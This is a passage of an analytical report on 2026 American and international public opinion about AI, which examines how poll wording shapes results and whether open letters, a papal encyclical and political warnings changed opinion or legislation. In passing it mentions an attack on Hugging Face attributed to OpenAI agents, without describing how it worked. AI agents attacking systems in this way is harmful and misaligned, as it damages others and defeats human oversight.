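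## What the public believes and wants

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

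Other pollsters get similar answers about speed. In February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. The Associated Press results include almost no unsure people, and those who would have said they were unsure seem mostly to have chosen "about right" or "too slow" instead. In a May Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

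Pew also asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that of 3,488 adults questioned from 22 to 28 June, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally.

Most of these worried people don't object to AI itself. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create it.

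### How many people fear extinction

The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from a poll for Politico. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combines all three groups in its headline. A figure of 37%, which leaves out those who saw only a moderate risk, would have been equally accurate.

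Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, an even higher figure. Other questions produce much lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In March 2025, 37% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

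| Pollster and date | What people were judging | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | Whether they are concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
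| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Their concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Events may explain some of the differences, because the two September polls followed the attack on Hugging Face and a month of warnings. But the questions' wording probably explains a lot. Quinnipiac's question contains both "could" and "potentially", so anyone who isn't sure that AI is harmless can reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". A voter has to believe much more than that to call extinction likely.

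The same person could also give answers that look contradictory. Someone who agrees with the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey would put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. That person might tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate or even significant, tell Quinnipiac's that it is very concerning, and tell The Argument's that extinction is unlikely. So the 63% doesn't show that the public is more frightened than the researchers. The 27% is better evidence of that, since "likely" normally means more than an even chance, and about half of the researchers put the figure at 5% or less. But even that comparison is unreliable, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public give very different probabilities depending on how they have to write them down.

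Most people who fear an AI catastrophe worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. American security practitioners similarly ranked misuse by adversaries far ahead of other threats.

### Slow down, pause or ban?

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls that offer both choices have similar results. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular option, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

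Politico's pollsters got a different result when they offered only a choice between pausing and continuing. They found that 48% thought AI was already "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. The poll had no option for people who wanted slower development, and many of them probably chose the pause. A similar question two weeks later included a middle option and found 30% support for stopping, so the 48% is not a reliable measure of that support.

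The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, showed the effect most clearly. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, and the questionnaire, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), includes three contests between the same policies:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Ban or "regulatory guardrails" | Guardrails 66%, ban 21% |
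| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails 78%, no regulation 8% |

The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved them safe. Support for it fell from 63% in the first contest to 21% in the second, though its wording was almost identical. Anyone who likes guardrails best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban over no regulation, but guardrails over the ban. At least 29% of the voters must have made both choices, since the 63% who made the first and the 66% who made the second add up to 129%. A campaigner could quote the first result as a mandate for a ban, and an AI company could quote the second as a rejection of one.

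The guardrails in the question were also very attractive, because the AI Policy Institute told voters they would stop people from making biological weapons with AI and keep AI from escaping human control. Supporters of a ban argue that nobody yet knows how to build such a safeguard for superintelligence. If they are right, voters were comparing a ban that governments could pass with a guardrail that doesn't yet exist. The question also didn't measure support for the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers would let companies keep improving AI well beyond today's level.

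On a question closer to the Statement, 82% of the same voters agreed that AI companies shouldn't build systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". At least 48% must therefore have both agreed with this and preferred guardrails to a ban. The two answers are compatible, because a rule that requires proof of control could count as a guardrail. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when a pollster mentions no drawback or alternative. Another question combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should ensure somebody deals with it, so the 84% who agreed may not all have believed both.

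The poll most favourable to a prohibition comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. The institute published the results on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, covers 2,000 American adults polled between 29 September and 5 October. Its well-known finding is that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all. This combines 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it with about 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe. Only the second group shares the position in the Statement, which would let the ban end.

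A sponsor's interest doesn't make a result false, but what respondents read before answering could have influenced them. Bryson Gillette mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" in its description of superhuman AI, which seems fair. It also told respondents that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within "months or even weeks", without mentioning researchers who doubt this. Respondents then rated a list of benefits and a list of dangers, so they had just been thinking about the dangers when they answered.

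Some answers suggest that people found the subject hard. When asked about the potential extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Few of those 23% can have been indifferent to extinction. They may have thought it too unlikely to matter, or been confused by having to rate reasons for *not* doing something. Some respondents also supported two policies that can't be followed at the same time. An immediate pause had 64% support and "slow, heavily regulated" development had 73%, so at least 37% supported both.

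The question about the Sanders–Casar bill also offered no alternative, such as a milder bill. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% were in favour and 25% were opposed. The firm published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't explain much of the support. But voters had to accept or reject both measures together, so someone who wanted the pause but disliked the permanent ban could have said yes.

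Together, these polls put most Americans closer to Pope Leo's call for a slower pace, or Amodei's call for tests and waiting periods, than to Sanders's position. But if Congress offered only a ban or nothing, many would choose the ban.

### Adding China to the question

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Officials who oppose a slowdown might say that people would answer differently if pollsters reminded them of China, but this poll did remind them. The wording may still have favoured caution, because "careful" is an appealing word and few people would describe themselves as wanting a careless approach.

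The AI Policy Institute also put the argument to voters in June. It described leaders who wanted to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors and officials who were worried about national security, and 69% of voters preferred to focus on reviewing models for safety, while 19% preferred to focus on opportunity. Support for working with other countries on shared safety standards was lower, at 55% with 26% against, when the question included a warning that this could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". A formal review of new models at home had 65% support when the objection was about red tape and slower innovation.

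That 10-point difference is only weak evidence, because the two questions were about different policies. A proper test would ask half the sample a question with the China argument and the other half the same question without it. Pollsters unintentionally did something similar when they used different wordings to ask about the pause proposed in 2023. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% support with what it called a somewhat more neutral wording, while YouGov found between 58% and 61%. Support varied by up to ten points, but a majority supported the pause in each of these polls.

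Most Americans seem to want to keep powerful AI from China more than they want to develop it faster than China does. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% preferred to give developers freedom to innovate. Slightly fewer than half of Ortutay and Sanders's respondents considered competition with China a highly important goal for the government, far fewer than said the same of human control or jobs. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told them she didn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

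### Fear without priority

People can fear AI without ranking it among their top political issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but didn't make AI a priority, about 2% thought so and did make it a priority. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes these numbers rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make a voter hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority.

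Perhaps these voters think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film *Terminator* to the Associated Press, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may say "likely" to express unease rather than a real expectation. Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical until people feel it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. But voters answering that question didn't have to weigh AI against food prices or healthcare.

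The harms people mention also depend on whether they see a list. In August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about particular dangers. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 77% were worried about political chaos caused by American rivals, 71% about too many people permanently losing their jobs, 66% about AI replacing relationships and 61% about the electricity AI uses. In April 2026 Fox News asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various things. The worst result was for privacy, with 63% saying "hurts" and 13% "helps" (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

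When people aren't given a list to choose from, they talk more about what AI may do to human character. In 2025, Pew asked Americans who considered AI a high risk to society to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by about a quarter of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Pope Leo shares this worry, as does Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico, who told the Associated Press that AI could make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections. Stewart was most concerned about children. Theusch was most concerned about jobs, starting with his own, and imagined driverless trucks on the motorway day and night.

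Of these fears, job losses are the closest to many people's lives. Pew found in June that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, while 5% expected more. Half of the 4,531 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

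Data centres are easier to oppose than AI models because people can see them and may have to live beside one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if its AI systems had no special rules, and 21% would allow it. When the alternative was a data centre with safety rules and job protections such as retraining, support for a ban fell to 38%. Some of the opposition is therefore about AI as well as noise, water and electricity. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

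### Party, age, sex and religion

Republicans and Democrats agree more about controlling AI than about how fast it should develop. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The Sanders–Casar proposal had the support of 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, even though two of the most left-wing members of Congress wrote it. But about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's supported a pause. Unlike wanting an off switch, saying that AI is moving too fast puts a Republican at odds with the president.

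Polls conflict on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, and called this the widest demographic split in its study. The Associated Press instead found people under 30 more concerned than those over 60. Polls about jobs conflict in the same way. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs, while CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

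The polls may disagree partly because they recruited people differently. NORC selects its panel at random from American households. The AI Policy Institute used people who had signed up to take online surveys, and Pew has found that such panels are especially unreliable for young adults, some of whom click through the questions to get paid. Young people may also have changed their minds between June and September. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less positive about AI that year, especially young adults. The polls conflict too much to support the claim that either the young or the old are the natural supporters of a slowdown.

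The difference between men and women is clearer. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Bryson Gillette found that women made up 56% of the people who wanted expert-level AI stopped or delayed, while men made up 64% of those content with how companies develop it now.

The largest gap in this research is data on religion. The AI Policy Institute reports its results by party, vote, age and sex but not by faith, and most other pollsters do the same. Lifeway surveyed only churchgoers, so its results can't show whether faith makes people more or less afraid of AI.

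### Outside the United States

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025. About half of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about it, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries and only 16% in South Korea. In India 89% trusted their own government to regulate AI well, but in Greece only 22% did. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

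Pew didn't survey China, but the public relations firm Edelman did. It found late in 2025 that 87% of people there trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes, but the gap is probably too large for that alone to explain. People whose living standards have risen quickly alongside new technology also have some reason to expect that to continue.

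Europeans are less hostile to AI than their strict laws might suggest. In a European Commission survey published in February 2025, 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, but 84% thought they needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in the same year that 72% of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it.

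How much people say they know about AI also varies by country. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI* (2026), a survey for Google in 21 countries, asked people how much they knew about AI tools. In India 39% said "a lot", compared with 8% in the United States, 6% in France and 4% in Japan. In France 27% said they knew nothing. Indians who answer international surveys are often more urban and educated than the country as a whole, which may account for part of their confidence.

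These international questions are mostly about AI at work and in daily life. People can trust the AI they use and still fear superintelligence, or dislike chatbots and think the idea of extinction from AI is absurd. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether the Chinese or Indian public would support an agreement to slow frontier AI.

### Whom people trust

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, while 3% had a lot. In a poll published in August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine named technology executives "to act responsibly on AI".

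Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 81% of respondents chose "don't trust" for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, the worst result. The figure was 79% for the investor Peter Thiel, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, but only 35% trusted him. Wilkins interprets these results as hatred, but the figures measure only distrust. Many young adults have probably never heard of Karp, and they may sensibly decline to trust a stranger with a powerful technology.

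When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, followed by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. However, people who knew least about what AI can already do most often chose the companies. The most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One person in five trusted nobody.

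People want the government to act on AI even though they have a low opinion of politicians. About four in ten told the Associated Press that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in February and March also found little faith in either party. Yet the AI Policy Institute found that 62% wanted the government to lead on safety standards, while 24% wanted companies to. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little. People who want the government to act may be thinking of agencies that inspect food or aircraft, which the public often trusts more than Congress.

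Americans also support one of the churches' main demands. In summer 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland found majorities of both parties in favour of an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, as Pope Francis had proposed to the G7. This doesn't show that he influenced them, and pollsters have seldom asked whether people trust churches on AI. A Gallup poll in July 2025 found that 57% of Americans viewed Pope Leo favourably and 11% unfavourably, but someone who admires him may still prefer an engineer's opinion on whether a model could escape control.

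In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. If 74% have little or no trust in the leaders, then at least roughly a quarter of Americans must think the warnings are sincere but not trust the leaders to deal with the danger.

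## Whether statements change opinion or policy

Jacob Coxon's resignation post had 24 million views within two days, and more than 70,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. These numbers measure reach. A statement has influence only if it changes what people believe, how they vote or what laws they pass. Campaigners usually report reach because it is easy to count, but view counts include people who scrolled past the warning, and most people who sign a petition probably agreed with it already.

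Internet searches are a slightly better measure, because searching requires some interest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. In polls, about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, with no strong sign of an increase. The search data suggest that few people looked for more information after the statements, though the statements may still have influenced people who heard about them in the news and didn't search.

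### Who takes a cue from whom

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of how elite cues work in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. To be influenced by a message, a person first has to receive it, which is more likely for people who follow the news. The person then has to accept it, which is less likely if the message comes from the other political side.

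Zaller's theory predicts that when leaders of all parties agree, attentive people in every party move towards the shared view. When leaders divide by party, attentive people divide the most, because they know best what their own side thinks. American opinion on the Vietnam War followed this pattern. In 1964, when most politicians backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than inattentive people did. By 1970, politicians had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war.

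Opinion on AI still looks more like opinion in 1964. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI hasn't become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political lines. Since then, Trump has called the warnings a conspiracy and Sanders has proposed a ban. If other politicians side with one or the other, Zaller's theory predicts that the gap between Democrats and Republicans will widen, most of all among people who follow politics closely.

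Catholics have already received conflicting signals about the encyclical. McLellan reports that Vice President Vance praised it, Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, read two paragraphs aloud at a press conference, and Bill Gates wrote that it laid "a strong foundation". But Peter Thiel said Pope Leo was acting as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. David Sacks liked what Leo wrote about human dignity but warned that governments could use regulatory powers to censor and spy on citizens.

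The closest precedent is Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after its release and found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Conservatives who knew about the encyclical tended to find the pope less credible on the subject. When a trusted figure disagrees with people's political allies, they can resolve the conflict by trusting the figure less.

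### What experiments have found

An experiment can show influence more directly than a poll. If researchers randomly choose who reads a message, any later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, with a short text under each. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

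The headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The evidence on distraction was mixed. In the first experiment, people who read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms slightly higher, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction complaint would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if every hypothesis were false. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance,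 and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

Individuals seem able to worry about both kinds of harm. Institutions may be different, because a committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, so the study did not measure whether the effect lasted.

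A message can change people's beliefs without leading them to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey tested 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

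This method produces a ranking, so it can't show how many people would have acted on any of the messages, and a theme that comes last may still persuade some people. People are also not always moved by what they say would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction message look weak.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

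There is much less evidence on messengers. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

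This suggests that an incident persuades people who distrust the messenger. But Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other things between the rounds. For example, the August script included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. A proper test would randomly assign half the participants to a script citing the executives and half to one citing the incident, with everything else the same.

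Some researchers have varied the messenger. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each received information from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI system. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences between sources.

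Agreement among scientists may matter more than who the individual scientists are. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people became more supportive of AI after reading about a scientific consensus. Most open letters aim for the opposite effect, but the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement relied on the same mechanism when they collected scientists' signatures. The studies did not test statements by a pope, pastor or senator, and the common belief that clergy have special authority on AI is still a guess.

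Longer arguments seem to move people further than headlines do. Organisers surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. This fits Zaller's theory, in which people who know a lot have more reasons to resist a new message. But the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and it is not known whether the changes in the newcomers' estimates lasted.

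### When is a change in the polls real?

Suppose a pollster asks a random sample of 1,000 people whether they are worried about AI, and 60% say yes. A bishop then publishes a warning. The pollster asks a new random sample of 1,000 the same question, and 63% say yes. The bishop's supporters will want to credit the warning, but each sample differs a little from the country by chance. The 95% margin of error on the change is

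1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/1000 + 0.63 × 0.37/1000) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 7.3, so the bishop may have had no effect at all. The pollster would need about 2,000 people in each sample just to bring the margin down to 3 points. Real polls usually do a little worse than this, because pollsters have to weight their samples to match the population.

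To measure a trend, pollsters must also ask the same question each time, so comparing Pew's February result on the pace of AI with the Associated Press's September result doesn't show one. Pew's question about whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited is more useful because Pew has repeated it for years.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Events since the previous survey listed |
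|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| August 2023 | 52% | The spread of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement |
| June 2025 | 50% | The later AI summits, reasoning models |
| June 2026 | 52% | The Statement on Superintelligence, the encyclical |

The 14-point rise by August 2023 is far too large to be chance. The 2-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026 could be, even with samples of about 5,000 and 3,500 people. If the Statement on Superintelligence and the encyclical changed this kind of concern, the effect was too small for Pew to detect. They could still have changed opinions on extinction or a ban, which a question about daily life largely doesn't measure. The June 2026 survey also preceded September's warnings, so it couldn't measure their effect.

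A clear rise in concern wouldn't show which event caused it. In the first half of 2023, people were using ChatGPT for the first time, reading that it might take their jobs and hearing scientists warn about extinction. Pew's respondents had experienced all of this by August, and many probably couldn't have said what worried them first. Events were also close together in 2026. The encyclical came out on 25 May and Trump signed his executive order on 2 June. Two days later, according to the Jesuit magazine America, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that slowing AI down would "likely be a good thing". Pew began its survey later in June. The effects of the September warnings are just as hard to separate from one another and from the effects of the news about Hugging Face.

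Pollsters could try to isolate the pope's influence by comparing Catholics with everyone else. If concern rose by 6 points among Catholics and 4 points among other people, he might have caused the extra 2. But a poll of 1,000 Americans includes only about 200 Catholics, so the margin of error on those 2 points would be about 11 points. Pollsters would need much larger samples to detect such a difference.

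### Statements that legislators used

Documents are better than polls for tracing influence on policy, because legislators sometimes write down what they are responding to. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate. It would stop companies from building AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI's safety, its economic effects and the centres themselves. In the bill's opening findings, Sanders quotes the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

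The call therefore reached a bill within five months, but Sanders had wanted the moratorium before he quoted the call, and the open letters gave him arguments for it. In December 2025 more than 200 advocacy groups asked Congress for a moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he mentioned jobs and children's development. Omaar (2026), who opposes the bill, accuses its sponsors in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* of choosing the moratorium first and collecting fears to justify it afterwards. The order of events is consistent with that accusation.

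Sanders was also selective about whom to name. He attributes the call for a prohibition to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", leaving out the clergy, the retired admiral, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Most of the other people he quotes run technology companies, although he includes a prediction about lost jobs from Jim Farley of Ford. The signatures from outside technology may have brought the statement much of its publicity, but Sanders evidently thought insiders would impress Congress more.

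By the time Sanders announced the ban on superintelligence in September, he was relying on other evidence. In August he had written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, reminding them of their companies' promises to stop if their systems became too risky to control, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders repeats those promises and describes the OpenAI agents' attack at length, but doesn't mention the Statement on Superintelligence. The promises were more useful to him than an expert's warning because he could accuse the companies of breaking them.

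Neither bill has become law. PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the moratorium as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and it was still in committee at the end of August, according to the bill tracker LegiScan (2026). ControlAI had a more direct effect in Britain because it drafted Alex Sobel's bill.

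### What followed the encyclical

The best-documented response to the encyclical in Congress came from Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley. He co-led a delegation from both parties to the Vatican in August 2026 and spoke to Leo there. He then wrote to the chief executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI to ask how they would align their technology with the encyclical, according to his office's *Khanna Co-leads Delegation to Vatican, Discusses Ethical Framework for AI* (2026). The encyclical clearly influenced Khanna, since he couldn't have written these letters without it. But he can't make the executives answer, and a company can easily reply that it respects human dignity without changing what it does.

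Church officials have tried to turn the encyclical into law. On 2 June the Jesuits of Canada and the United States sent congressional leaders a guide to the policies it implies. Chris Kellerman, the priest who wrote the guide, told the magazine *America* that neither party in Congress had a clear position on AI, which he thought would help. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that Catholic policy experts heard the encyclical come up in conversations about children's online safety and workers' rights. In August, Leo urged Catholic legislators to establish oversight of AI, according to *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (Arocho Esteves, 2026).

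These Catholic advocates are judging their own side's success, and a conversation may not lead to a vote. Soon after the encyclical appeared, Elham Tabassi, who directs AI research at the Brookings Institution, predicted that it would influence discussion but not drive legislation, McLellan reports. She has been right about federal law so far, and the encyclical has clearly influenced discussion.

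Some of the credit given to Leo rests only on timing. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* links the encyclical to the executive order Trump signed eight days after its release. But officials had already drafted a version that Trump rejected in May, and the order is about cyberattacks and omits most of what Leo asked for. Articles about the pope's influence also cite a software engineer in North Carolina who won a religious exemption from using AI at work. She is a Unitarian Universalist who applied in April, and Gil (2026) acknowledges in *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* that her employer agreed before the encyclical came out.

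### The pause that never came

The 2023 pause letter is the clearest example of a statement that reached many people without achieving its aim. It drew more than 30,000 signatures but led to neither a pause nor a moratorium. In June 2026 Sanders complained that Congress had done nothing since, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). He exaggerated slightly, since senators held hearings and the private AI Insight Forums, but Congress passed no law to limit frontier training.

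The letter failed in 2023 but was still useful three years later, when Sanders quoted it. A statement's influence is therefore hard to judge soon after it appears. But people remember the old letters that somebody quoted again and forget the rest, so a few such successes can make open letters look more effective than they usually are.

### AI in the midterm elections

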